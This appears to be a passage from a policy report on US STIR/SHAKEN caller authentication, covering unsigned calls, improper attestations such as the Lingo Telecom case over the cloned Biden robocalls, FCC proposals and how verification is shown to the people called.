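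Banks have a similar conflict of interest, since they profit from the customers they vet. US law leaves the vetting to them but requires them to keep records and undergo independent audits. The FCC has proposed requiring records of the upstream checks, but has only asked whether to require audits. Audits seem more important than records, because a provider that doesn't want to find problems can collect every required document and ignore the contents.

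Having outside firms do the vetting would not remove the conflict of interest, because those firms would also depend on fees from the companies that hire them. FCC staff already have a similar worry about certification authorities. Under the May proposal, providers could hire outside vetters but would remain responsible for the result, which at least gives them a reason to choose competent ones.

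The FCC is also considering whether public pressure could change providers' incentives. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a public scorecard (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard*, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026), the scorecard would rate phone companies on how well they protect consumers from illegal robocalls, making the companies easy to compare. A mobile company with a poor rating could lose subscribers. A poor rating would matter less to a wholesale carrier unknown to the public, unless other phone companies used the ratings to decide whose calls to accept.

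## Calls that arrive without a signature

Vetting signers helps only with calls that arrive signed, and nearly half of calls still don't. The software company TransNexus found that 54.8% of the calls it measured in August 2026 had a signature when they reached the receiving phone company (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). That was the highest share it had seen, more than five years after signing became compulsory.

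### What the coverage figures count

TransNexus sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software to phone companies. Its figure covers calls its customers received from other phone companies, so it leaves out calls between two subscribers of the same company. Of these calls, 33.8% had an A, 5.7% a B and 8.0% a C. These add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.

The share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38.0% in September 2025, the lowest in 18 months according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), even though more providers were signing calls. It was back up to 44.4% in December. Part of the rise since then may come from a change in whose calls TransNexus counts. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* drew on "well over a hundred" phone companies, while the August figures drew on "hundreds".

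Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells robocall analytics, found a much wider range. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), 85% of the traffic that the largest US carriers exchanged with one another in 2025 had a signature, compared with 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers. The large carriers' share was already 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024), so they made no visible progress in two years.

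The figures differ mainly because they describe different calls. AT&T and Verizon have largely modern networks. TransNexus's customers receive calls from companies of all sizes, often through intermediate carriers, so it makes sense that their figure lies between the two from TNS. Neither TNS nor TransNexus has a random sample of American calls, and both earn money from the problem they are measuring. TNS launched a service for moving small carriers off older networks a month before it reported how far behind they were. The numbers may still be right, but no neutral count is available to check them against.

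Counting unsigned calls at delivery also doesn't show which were never signed and which lost their signature on the way. In 2025 the FCC used a TransNexus figure to estimate that as many as 57.2% of calls signed at the start might arrive unsigned. This is an upper limit because it counts every unsigned call as one that lost its signature.

### How a call loses its token

When the Columbus clinic phones its patient in Cleveland, the clinic's phone company signs the call and passes it to another carrier, often the cheapest one available. That carrier may use an older link based on time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call a fixed slot on a shared line. The signaling on these links has no place for the Identity header that carries the token, so the carrier drops the token when it converts the call. Converting the call back to internet format doesn't restore it.

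Adei and colleagues illustrate this with two routes between the same pair of phone companies, one using internet links all the way and the other crossing two older links. The clinic's call could arrive signed one day and unsigned the next because a carrier in the middle switched to a cheaper route that crosses the older links.

Tokens also get lost on internet-based networks. Carriers often end the incoming session and start a new one to bill for the call and apply their own routing rules, and this frequently removes the header that carries the token. FCC rules allow an intermediate provider to remove a token if it has to for technical reasons or reasonably believes the token threatens its network.

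Small losses at each handoff add up quickly. Suppose a call passes through four handoffs, and each independently keeps the token with a probability of 0.85. The chance that the token survives all four is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. The 0.85 figure is invented, but it shows how about half of all calls can arrive unsigned even when each handoff usually keeps the token.

A carrier further along the route can sign the call again, but it can't recover what the first company knew about the caller. Current rules require only the first intermediate provider to do this, and only when it receives an unsigned call directly from the originating provider. It normally signs with a C. If the call then crosses another older link, that signature is lost too.

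The law gives phone companies little reason to hurry to authenticate calls on older networks. Under the TRACED Act, the FCC must let providers that depend on these networks delay authentication there until a suitable method exists and is reasonably available. In the meantime, a provider can either upgrade or show that it is taking part in industry work on such a method. A small rural company can therefore comply for years without delivering any tokens over its old lines.

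### Providers that did not have to sign

Some calls have no signature because the caller's phone provider was not required to add one. The FCC gave providers with 100,000 or fewer lines two extra years to start signing calls, until June 2023, because signing would have cost them a lot relative to their revenue. It later cut the extension to one year, until June 2022, for small providers that sell calling over other companies' connections, because it concluded that they were a likely source of illegal robocalls.

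Two extensions remain, one for providers that cannot get an SPC token and one for small satellite companies that use American numbers. FCC staff kept both in *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) but found that neither was a significant barrier to full adoption.

Few companies seem to need the first extension. FCC staff reviewed the 338 filings that claimed it, 3.2% of the Robocall Mitigation Database, for the agency's May proposals, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). In 272 of them, the company said it did not control the necessary equipment, which is grounds for a different exemption. Staff found the reasons in another 57 inadequate. The other nine came from relay services, which help people with hearing or speech disabilities make calls.

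The FCC now proposes to end this extension. It had planned to end the satellite extension too, but after the satellite industry's trade association objected in May, the agency only asked for comments on it. Nine companies claim the satellite extension, so keeping it would have little effect on coverage.

The exemption for companies without their own equipment matters more. A reseller has nowhere to install signing software, so the wholesaler that supplies it is supposed to sign its calls. But the wholesaler knows the reseller rather than the person calling. Some wholesalers also appear to think they are just passing the calls along, so they sign with a C.

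In 2025 the FCC asked whether to abolish this exemption. It has since decided to keep it, reasoning that a company can't sign calls with equipment it doesn't have. Under the May proposals, a reseller that serves callers directly would instead choose the attestation level, and the wholesaler would have to use it. This would put the decision with the company that knows the caller, but the wholesaler might have to sign a call with an A without any evidence of its own. The FCC has asked whether the technical standard permits that.

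This confusion can hurt legitimate callers. Convo, a video relay service for people who are deaf or have other disabilities, told the FCC that its phone company intended to give its users' calls a C and that it had no commercially workable way to fix this. The calls would look less trustworthy because of how the service connects to the network.

### Calls from abroad

A gateway provider must sign a call from abroad, normally with a C, only if the call displays a US number and continues over an internet link. Calls that display foreign numbers can reach an American phone without a signature.

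Foreign fraudsters can avoid a C attestation by making their calls look domestic. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that illegal callers typically set up phone companies in the United States. The American company places the first call, and when someone answers, a second call over the internet connects that person to a scammer overseas. The first call can carry a valid signature that identifies an American company, even though the person speaking is abroad. In the association's data, most illegal calls start inside the United States for this reason.

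The FCC wants to define a foreign provider by where the company was formed instead of where it provides service. This would catch a foreign company that rents space for a server in New York, but not one whose owners register a new company in Delaware. In those cases, the agency is relying on other phone companies to find out who their upstream providers really are.

ATIS is working on a way to verify calls from other countries, including those that haven't adopted STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC has asked whether American authorities could act against a foreign company that misused such a system. Without that power, cross-border signing could give illegal calls from abroad a better signature than they get now.

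### How suspicious an unsigned call is

Whether it makes sense to distrust a call that arrives unsigned depends on how many legal calls also arrive unsigned. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 calls are illegal and never signed, the other 970 are legal and always signed at the start, and all 1,000 pass through four handoffs.

| Chance that each handoff keeps the token | Legal calls that arrive signed | Legal calls that arrive unsigned | Illegal share of all unsigned calls |
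|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 52% | 464 | 6% |
| 99% | 96% | 38 | 44% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 4 | 89% |

In the first row, a phone company that blocked every unsigned call would stop 464 legal calls along with the 30 illegal ones. Blocking becomes reasonable only when nearly every handoff works, so most of the benefit of signing comes when adoption is nearly complete. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) similarly describes coverage of 43.5% as too low for signatures to be effective in deciding how to treat calls.

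The example is also too favorable, because many illegal calls are signed. ZipDX, a conference-calling company, told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. If 65% of the illegal calls in the example started out signed, illegal calls would make up about 4% of the unsigned calls in the first row, barely above their 3% share of all calls.

If a large carrier checks its customers and signs every call, fraudsters can switch to a small company that has old equipment and checks its customers less. TNS reports that fraudsters hide robocall campaigns among smaller carriers for this reason. Signing more of the calls between AT&T and Verizon does little to stop them as long as other companies will carry their calls.

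A dishonest provider can also sign its calls and then deliberately send them over an older link that drops the signature. It can claim that it followed the rules, while the receiving company never sees the signature that would identify it. TransNexus suspects that some providers do this to "launder their identity", and ACA International, which represents debt collectors, has told the FCC the same about scam calls. The incentive is clear, but the evidence is mostly suspicion. Carriers have always picked cheap routes, and an outsider can't tell whether a carrier chose an older link for its price or to remove the signature. The FCC is asking what evidence would show intent.

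### Sending the token by a separate channel

If older links can't carry the token, phone companies can send it over the internet while the call takes its usual route. In July 2021, the industry approved a standard for this, called out-of-band STIR/SHAKEN. Before handing a call to an older link, a provider puts the token in a database run by an outside company. That company copies the token to every other such database in the country, and the receiving provider looks it up by the calling and called numbers.

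The copying makes tokens easy to find but gives every database operator a view of calls nationwide. A provider with a valid certificate can also fetch tokens for calls it has nothing to do with. Adei and colleagues designed an alternative called Sidecar, which works as follows:

1. The provider that is about to lose the token takes the two phone numbers and the time of the call, scrambles them, and sends the result to several servers, three in the recommended setup. Each server applies its own secret key without learning the numbers. The provider unscrambles the answers and combines them into a secret for that call.
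2. The provider uses this secret to encrypt the token and to choose three storage servers, where it leaves copies.
3. The receiving provider already has the numbers and time from the call. It obtains the same secret in the same way, finds the copies and decrypts the token.
4. The storage servers soon delete their copies, and the first group of servers regularly replace their keys. As long as one of them has erased its old key, nobody can decrypt a token that a storage server secretly kept.

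Every request also has a group signature, which proves that the sender is a member of the system without revealing which one. The main remaining weakness is that a dishonest member could retrieve a token by guessing both numbers and the exact time while the token was still in storage.

In tests on ten small cloud servers, Sidecar added a median of about 0.4 seconds to call connection time. When 2,000 simulated providers sent requests, Sidecar completed 54.31% of the requests within a three-second limit, compared with 3.74% for the researchers' own version of the industry system. Both systems were badly overloaded, so the test shows how they fail rather than how they would perform with enough servers.

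The researchers estimate that 78% of calls between carriers cross at least one link that can't carry the token. They simulated the phone network because real maps aren't available, and assumed that 56% of providers could sign calls. Their estimate looks high. If 78% of calls lost their token for good, only 22% would arrive signed, about half the share TransNexus was measuring at the time. However, some carriers may have signed calls again after the token was lost.

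In April 2025, the FCC proposed to decide whether any existing method of authenticating calls on older networks satisfies the TRACED Act, and whether to make one compulsory by a fixed date. A favorable finding would remove the legal basis for the open-ended extension. The proposal was still pending in May 2026. The agency would prefer that companies replace their older networks so that they can use ordinary STIR/SHAKEN. Adei and colleagues doubt that this will happen everywhere, given the cost and the number of countries involved. They add that a separate channel would still be useful afterwards, because internet-based carriers also strip headers.

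### Refusing unsigned calls

The FCC's May 2026 proposals are more forceful. They would prohibit providers from deliberately choosing a route that can't carry the token when one that can is available. Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block unsigned calls that display a US number and reach them over an internet link. Emergency calls and calls that a gateway provider receives from abroad would be exempt. Calls arriving over older links could continue, but an intermediate provider would have to sign them before passing them on over the internet.

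These rules would work best together. If the FCC only blocked unsigned internet calls, a dishonest provider could switch to older links, where the blocking rule wouldn't apply. The agency has raised this possibility and asked whether its ban on deliberate routing would be enough to prevent it. But a provider that gave up its internet connections altogether could truthfully say it had no other route.

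Consumer Reports (2026) strongly supports closing the loopholes. VON (2026), which represents internet calling companies, wants any blocking requirement delayed until the move away from older networks is complete. The exception for older links answers much of this objection, because a clinic's call that lost its token on such a link would get a new signature instead of being blocked. Legitimate calls whose headers disappear on internet-based networks are at greater risk. The FCC would require a carrier that removes a token on purpose to sign the call again, but it is still asking whether this is technically feasible.

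If the rules work, the share of signed calls should rise sharply, but many of the new signatures would be C's from carriers in the middle of the route. Those would help investigators see where a token disappeared without giving the patient's phone company any new information about the clinic. The share of calls with A or B signatures is therefore a better measure of progress than the share with any signature. In August 2026 it was 39.5%.

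### Canada and Chile

Canada chose the same method as the United States, STIR/SHAKEN, and made it compulsory five months later. The method has the same trouble there with foreign calls and older networks. France has also made STIR/SHAKEN compulsory. Altwlkany and colleagues report that China published its own caller ID standard in 2024.

Chile puts the label in the phone number itself. Since 13 August 2025, commercial calls have had to display a number that starts with 600 if the person has an existing relationship with the caller, or 809 if the call is unsolicited advertising. Every network can carry a phone number, so the label passes through older links that destroy a token, and people can read it before they answer. It also gives them some idea of the call's purpose, which an American signature does not.

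But the prefix doesn't prove who is calling. A fraudster can display an ordinary number, or a false one starting with 600, and the receiving phone company has no signature to check. A country could use both Chile's system, which makes honest telemarketers easier to recognize and ignore, and STIR/SHAKEN, which is meant to expose callers who lie about their number.

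## Attestations the signer had not earned

A call with an A-level attestation can still come from someone who has no right to the number displayed. In some cases the signing provider lied, and in others it gave an A without knowing enough about the caller or the number.

### How a provider comes to know too little

The FCC's May 2026 *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* describes two forms of the knowledge gap. In one, the caller's number came from another provider, as with the call center that displays an insurer's number.

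In the other case, the caller buys phone service from a reseller, which may itself buy from another reseller, so there can be several companies between the caller and the signing provider. If the signing provider assigned the numbers to the reseller, the calls can still qualify for an A attestation, like those of the patient management platform.

Both gaps can affect the same call. For example, a caller behind two resellers may display a number that has never had any connection to the signing provider.

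A dishonest caller can also get an A from a provider that knows everything the standard requires it to know. Suppose a fraudster registers a company, passes the provider's checks and rents 500 numbers. The calls then meet every condition for an A and display a genuine number, even though what the caller says is fraudulent.

SIM farms, racks of SIM cards that software controls remotely, probably produce many such calls. TNS (2026) estimates that they accounted for more than 15% of the calls it tagged as spam. Each call displays the number that the mobile company assigned to the card, so the company has good grounds for giving it an A attestation.

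### The cloned Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which a recorded voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. Making the recording took publicly available software, an acquaintance's help and $150, according to a commissioner's statement published by the FCC (2024).

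People's phones displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was also treasurer of a group urging voters to write in Biden's name. Neither the former chair nor the spouse who held the phone account had agreed to the use of the number.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces the calls' route. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life sent 3,978 of the calls through Lingo Telecom, which put them on the public network and signed them all with an A attestation. Lingo had not assigned the number, and two companies stood between it and Kramer, so the calls had both knowledge gaps. Lingo did know Life, which could have justified a B attestation.

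Lingo gave the FCC two explanations. In February 2024 it said a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls with an A. In March it said it had followed its own policy, which allowed an A for numbers from other providers if the customer certified that it had verified them. Life had certified this on a one-page tick-box form that Lingo had written, dated 2 July 2021, two days after signing became compulsory. The FCC said it remained unclear which explanation was accurate.

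The second explanation had some support in the technical standard, which accepts business agreements as evidence, even for numbers from other providers. Lingo also cited its earlier research on Life and the traffic Life had sent over 16 years as a customer. But the FCC found that a provider can't rely on a blanket form that "shifts the entire responsibility for compliance on to the customer". Lingo had no evidence about this number, and apparently no practice of checking whether such forms were reliable.

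The agency added that proper customer checks would probably have exposed the hoax. Checking Life itself probably would not have, because it was a real company with a long record. Lingo would have had to ask about the number, or ask Life whose message it was sending.

The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls its staff had verified. Shortly before the FCC published the notice, Lingo disclosed that it had given A-level attestations to 13,235 calls from Life displaying that number. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left the extra calls out of the fine.

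Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, payable in four installments over a year. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), the company admitted only the facts about how it had signed the calls. It also accepted a compliance plan that runs until August 2027 and can be extended if Lingo breaks it. Under the plan, Lingo may give an A attestation only when it provided the caller's number itself, which is stricter than the industry standard. It also may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for carrying calls.

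The finding against Lingo was based on the token's false statement about the number, not on the cloned voice that attracted most of the public attention. Lingo would have broken the same rule if Kramer had hired an actor or read out the message himself.

### What happened to Kramer

In September 2024, the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million for illegal spoofing. CyberScoop reported that the agency would turn to the Justice Department for collection if he did not pay within 30 days. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025, although he had admitted being responsible for the calls.

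The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued Kramer and three companies in March 2024. Two of the companies, Life and Voice Broadcasting, settled (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Consent Judgment*, 2025). Kramer never appeared in court. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment against him on all four counts, though with a different injunction from the one the plaintiffs wanted (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025). The district judge agreed in November and ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500.

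Insurance Journal (2025) reported that December that Kramer said he would not pay, calling the lawsuit a publicity stunt and pointing to his acquittal on 22 counts. He had also refused to pay the FCC's fine. The company that signed the calls had agreed to pay a penalty and change its practices, but almost two years after the calls, the man who ordered them was still refusing to pay anything.

### How often illegal calls get an A

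The FCC's May 2026 proposals cite several measurements to show that Lingo's case was not isolated. The measurements all come from companies or trade groups with an interest in the result.

| Calls counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal calls | 48% had an A | Numeracle, which sells identity checks for callers |
| Robocalls from the most prolific robocall signers | 93.4% had an A | Numeracle |
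| 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half had an A or a B | The American Bankers Association and other groups, whose members include companies that fraudsters imitate |
| Calls from invalid numbers at "certain top tier carriers", first half of 2025 | About 8% had an A | TNS, which sells call analytics, from its internal data |
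| Calls from invalid numbers at other carriers, first half of 2025 | 57% had an A | TNS |

The results for invalid numbers are the clearest evidence of improper attestation. No customer can have a right to a number that isn't in use, so an A attestation on such a call is wrong whatever the caller intended. In these results, large carriers also make this mistake, though much less often than smaller ones. But callers who display invalid numbers are unusual, and the same carriers may do better or worse with ordinary spoofing.

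TNS later reported that "up to 13%" of traffic from invalid numbers had an A attestation in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the 57% figure for smaller carriers in the first half of that year, unless the two figures cover different groups of carriers or count the traffic differently.

The bankers' sample is closer to the fraud that people face. These calls illegally displayed real companies' numbers, so any A attestation was false. A B attestation was not necessarily false, because a provider that gives a B claims only to know its customer. The result combines the two levels, so it doesn't show how many providers made a false statement about the number. It does show that for many of these calls, a provider vouched that it could identify its customer.

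Numeracle's 48% figure covers all illegal calls, including those from numbers the callers had properly rented. An A-level attestation on one of those calls may have been correct. Even an honest carrier would give some illegal calls an A, though Numeracle told the FCC that the data show that trusting carriers to grade themselves has failed.

The 93.4% covers only the worst signers. TransNexus publishes a similar measurement every month, and in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 98.6% of all the calls they signed, a C to 1.4% and a B to none. These providers may give every customer an A by default, or they may specialize in renting numbers to robocallers, and the percentages don't show which.

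ZipDX told the FCC that providers also sometimes give a call a lower level than it deserves so that the call attracts less scrutiny. A provider that starts an illegal call and signs it with a C looks like a company that merely passed the call along.

### How much an A should reassure

Bayes' rule shows how much an A should change the receiving company's odds that a call is legal. The company multiplies its earlier odds by the share of legal calls that get an A, divided by the share of illegal calls that get one. If the two shares are equal, an A doesn't change the odds.

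Take 10,000 signed calls and make three assumptions:

- 300 of them, or 3%, are illegal. This number is invented.
- 62% of legal calls get an A. This was the share of all signed calls with an A in TransNexus's July 2026 data, and the example assumes that it holds for the legal ones.
- 48% of illegal calls get an A. This is Numeracle's figure, applied here to signed calls only.

Before looking at the attestation level, the odds that a call is legal are 9,700 to 300, or about 32 to 1. An A changes them as follows:

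```
(9,700 / 300) × (0.62 / 0.48) = 32.3 × 1.29 = 41.8
```

The odds rise to about 42 to 1. In terms of calls, 6,014 legal ones and 144 illegal ones have an A, so the chance that a call with an A is illegal is 2.3%, compared with 3% for all signed calls. The result would be very different if illegal calls seldom got an A:

| Share of illegal calls that get an A | Illegal calls with an A | Chance that a call with an A is illegal | Odds that it is legal |
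|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 186 | 3.0% | 32 to 1 |
| 48% | 144 | 2.3% | 42 to 1 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.5% | 200 to 1 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.05% | 2,000 to 1 |

The 32 to 1 figure is high largely because most calls are legal anyway, but people need help most with calls that are already suspicious. Suppose half of all calls from someone claiming to be on a bank's fraud team are illegal, and that legal and illegal calls of this kind get an A at the same rates as in the example. An A would then raise the chance that the call is legal from 50% to 56%, which is too low to justify reading out an account number.

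The levels look more informative in TransNexus's own data. In July 2026, robocalls made up 3.5% of all calls, but only 1.7% of calls with an A, compared with 5.2% of those with a B and 8.7% of those with a C. This implies that robocalls got an A about half as often as other calls did. But the company counts all robocalls, many of which are legal, so its data can't replace the 48% in the example. Blocking every call with a C would still be a mistake, since more than nine in ten were not robocalls.

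An average also hides the differences between signers. When a provider gives an A to 98.6% of its calls, its A's barely distinguish good customers from bad ones. An A from a provider that checks every number is much stronger evidence. The certificate identifies the signer, so it makes sense for the receiving company to judge the level together with the signer's record. This doesn't work for a new provider that has no record yet.

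### What the level was meant to vouch for

Phone companies can reasonably respond to some of these figures by saying that an A applies to the number, not to the caller's intentions. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, two trade groups for phone companies, told the FCC in November 2025 that the system can reduce illegal spoofing and identify the originating provider, but doesn't show who the caller is or what the call is about. By that standard, an A on a fraudster's properly rented number is a success, because the receiving company has learned something true about the number.

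The FCC has used a similar test. The TRACED Act requires it to assess every three years how well the authentication technology works, and to revise or replace it if that would serve the public interest. In its first report, in 2022, the agency assessed how well STIR/SHAKEN authenticates caller ID rather than whether illegal calls had become rarer, since signing was only one of several measures against them. It concluded that the system was effective when providers implemented it properly.

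Judging a tool by its own job is fair, but the condition about proper implementation makes the test very hard to fail. Lingo's false A-level attestations, for example, would count as improper implementation and so would not change the verdict on the technology. Congress asked about the technology, so the FCC had some reason to assess it separately from the companies using it, but the person receiving a call depends on both.

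The defense also accounts only for illegal calls from rented numbers. An A on a bank's spoofed number or on an invalid number falsely certifies the caller's right to use that number. By its second triennial report, in 2025, the FCC had acknowledged that improper attestations were a problem. A false A can also help an illegal call get past the software that blocks and labels calls.

INCOMPAS and the Alliance want a broader test that includes the effect on illegal calls. The Voice on the Net Coalition (2025), or VON, argues against judging the system on its own, or before older networks have been replaced. It adds that investigators could save time by starting a traceback with the provider that signed the call. That benefit holds even when the attestation is false, as long as the signature arrives. But waiting for newer networks would not make the attestation levels more accurate, because those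 networks would deliver false A's as reliably as correct ones.

### Delegate certificates

Delegate certificates address the gap that arises when the number came from another provider. For the insurer's call center, they work like this:

1. With the insurer's agreement, the company that assigned the insurer's numbers issues the call center a certificate covering the numbers it may display.
2. The call center signs each outgoing call with its own private key and includes the certificate.
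3. The call center's phone company checks the signature, confirms that the certificate covers the displayed number, and traces the certificate back to the company that assigned it.
4. The phone company then signs the call in the usual way, with its own certificate, and can give it an A.

The call center has to sign each call because anyone can copy a certificate.

If an A attestation had required a delegate certificate in the New Hampshire case, Life would have needed one from the company that had assigned the former party chair's number, and that company would have had no reason to issue it. Without the certificate, Lingo would have had no basis for more than a B. The calls could still have gone out, since no rule requires phone companies to block calls with a B, and Lingo would not have learned about Kramer from the certificate.

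The method also wouldn't affect a fraudster who rents numbers, because the company that assigned them could properly issue certificates for them. The FCC is asking whether that company could be held accountable for illegal calls made with its certificates. If so, such companies would have a stronger reason to find out who is renting their numbers.

A certificate is also useless if the signing provider won't accept it. In 2024, the FCC declined to require providers to accept delegate certificates, partly because it had too little evidence about the costs and benefits. It is now asking how widely companies use them and whether to require providers to accept them. It also raises the possibility of a central database of who holds each number, which a signing provider could check without needing anything from the caller.

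### Writing the levels into law

The FCC's current rules don't define attestation levels A, B and C. They require providers to implement the industry's standards, and the FCC pursued Lingo for failing to do that fully. In May 2026 the agency proposed adding the levels and their conditions to its own rules, which would give it a firmer basis for penalties.

ATIS warned the FCC in October 2025, in a proceeding about older networks, that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". Engineers can change a standard whenever they find a problem, while changing a federal rule can take years. The FCC believes the attestation levels are settled enough to write into law, but has asked whether ATIS plans to revise them.

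The proposed definition of improper attestation covers any level that conflicts with the standard or the FCC's rules, including one inconsistent with what the provider knows *or is required to know* about the call. The italicized phrase would make it harder for a provider to defend a false A attestation by saying it never checked.

The proposals would also let a provider claim to know its customer, as an A or a B requires, only if it had met the FCC's know-your-customer rules, or the rules for upstream providers if the customer was a reseller. The narrower rules for proving a customer's right to a number would exclude a general promise like the one on Life's form.

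The FCC also proposes letting resellers choose the attestation level for their own customers' calls, which would help only if the resellers are honest. Lingo had similarly used its form to leave the checking to a company closer to the caller.

The FCC's proposal would forbid providers from willfully giving a call an attestation level that is too high or too low. "Willfully" may not require an intention to deceive, because the FCC had already called Lingo's violation apparently willful in a case mainly about failing to check. Providers would also have to base the level only on the official conditions. The agency is worried that some might sell a higher level as part of a product, or threaten to lower a customer's level to get something from them. It has asked whether anyone has evidence of this.

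The FCC gives two different accounts of why improper attestations happen. In one paragraph it says the primary cause is that the standard doesn't specify which practices are allowed, and in the next it says the main driver is the presence of dishonest providers. Clearer rules would help a lot with the first cause, since a careful company could follow them. They would help less with the second, because a dishonest provider can ignore even a precise rule until someone revokes its token.

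## What the person called sees

When the Columbus clinic's call reaches Cleveland with a valid signature and an A-level attestation, the patient may see a green checkmark, a spam warning, both, or only a number. Phone companies have to check signatures, but they can choose whether to tell the patient the result.

### From the signature to the screen

The patient's phone company can send the handset a short code indicating that the number passed verification, or add "[V]" to the caller's name, but it usually does this only for an A. According to the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), the draft of a proposal on caller names, the phone may then show a checkmark while it rings, during the call, only in the list of recent calls, or never. Verizon told the agency that handset makers, not phone companies, control the display. Most Samsung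 phones show a checkmark, while Apple's 2019 version put it in the list of recent calls. Two patients with the same phone company can therefore see different things when the clinic calls.

Labels such as "spam likely" come from analytics software. The software estimates a call's risk from the number's recent activity (how many calls come from it, how long they last, and how many people answer), from complaints, and increasingly from the attestation level.

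Suppliers don't publish their formulas, but a simplified calculation shows why an A attestation may have little effect. It uses the 3% share of illegal calls and the attestation rates from the earlier example, plus two invented ratios.

| Evidence about the call | How common it is among illegal calls compared with legal ones | Chance that the call is illegal |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 3% |
| It has an A | 0.77 times | 2.3% |
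| The number makes many very short calls | 10 times | 19% |
| Several people have complained about the number | 5 times | 54% |

Without the A, the final figure would be 61%. The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but they aren't quite, because a number that makes more calls also attracts more complaints.

A phone company that labels every call scoring above 50% would put a warning on this one despite its A-level attestation. It could also send a checkmark to the handset, because the warning and the checkmark come from separate processes. The FCC acknowledges in its draft that this could confuse people. If the score is high enough, the company may block the call, and the person never learns that anyone phoned.

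### How people read the marks

In 2021, the year signing became compulsory, Sherman, Delgado and colleagues studied whether people could understand its results (*Characterizing User Comprehension in the STIR/SHAKEN Anti-Robocall Standard*). They surveyed 806 consumers about what phone companies should do with each type of authenticated or unauthenticated call. They also tested how people interpreted different warning designs and interviewed 20 people about how they would react.

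People had trouble fully understanding the indicators, and their misreadings led to behavior the indicators were not meant to produce. The warning's design, people's own preferences, and their grasp of what authentication means all affected how they read the warning. Twenty interviews are enough to show that people misread the indicators, but too few to measure how often. People may also respond to a real call differently from how they say they would in an interview.

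*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) found that people pay attention to scam warnings spoken aloud. Spoken warnings also reach blind users, who miss a green checkmark unless their phone reads it out.

The FCC worries that people will take a checkmark to mean that a call isn't a scam. That would be a serious mistake, since by one company's count nearly half of illegal calls have an A-level attestation, the highest level.

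Australia marks text messages that fail a check instead of those that pass. Pothapala and colleagues report that since 1 July 2026, phone companies there have had to label texts "Unverified" if the sender name isn't in an official register, and to group them separately. There is no equivalent for voice calls. If American phones labeled unsigned calls this way today, the warning would appear on nearly half of calls from other phone companies, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

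### Adding a name, a logo and a reason

In 2023, several companies told the FCC that the databases used to look up callers' names are often out of date, sometimes contradict one another, and can be manipulated by callers who want people to pick up.

Rich Call Data puts the name in the signed token instead. The caller's phone company supplies it and can add a logo, a photo, a location or the reason for the call. The clinic's patient could see the clinic's name and "appointment reminder" before answering. The receiving company can check that nobody altered these details on the way. The IETF published the standards in July 2025. One of them allows companies to send the details outside the signed token, where they lack this protection.

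An A-level attestation doesn't cover the caller's name. A separate ATIS standard requires the signing provider to vet the name, but the receiving company can't see how well the provider did so, just as it can't see how well the provider chose the attestation level. The name travels with the token, so both are lost if the call crosses an older network link.

Companies sell this kind of display as "branded calling". TransUnion, Numeracle, Hiya, Twilio and TNS all offer versions, and the FCC could not fully establish which use Rich Call Data and which are proprietary. Branded Calling ID uses Rich Call Data, according to TransNexus' *FCC proposes new SHAKEN caller identity rules*. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, announced in September 2025 that the service would launch on Verizon's network.

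### The October 2025 proposal

On 28 October 2025, the FCC proposed that a phone company that tells a handset that a call has A-level attestation must also send it a verified caller name. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025) would not require anyone to show the attestation, so a phone company could comply by dropping the checkmark and sending no name.

The FCC asked whether to make Rich Call Data the required method, and whether to require it for all calls on internet-based networks. It also proposed telling people when a call comes from abroad and banning such calls from displaying US numbers. Under that ban, the insurer's overseas call center could no longer show the teacher an Ohio number, even with the insurer's permission.

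The FCC cited a survey in which 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed the caller's name. Adding a logo raised this to only 76%, and adding the reason for the call raised it to only 78%. TransUnion, which sells branded calling, reports that customers are up to 105% more likely to answer a branded call. These figures measure whether people answer, which is what the clinic wants, but a fraudster with a convincing name would benefit just as much.

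The comment period ended in February 2026. In May the FCC still called the rule a proposal, and it does not appear to have adopted the rule since.

### Whether a false name is worse than none

Consumer groups like the idea of verified names but do not want them required yet. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which three other groups joined, argue that inaccurate caller information is "worse than no caller identification information at all" because it makes people less careful. They cite evidence from ZipDX of recent branded calls in which the name on the screen did not match the name the caller gave. These callers also used a different number for each call and ignored requests to stop.

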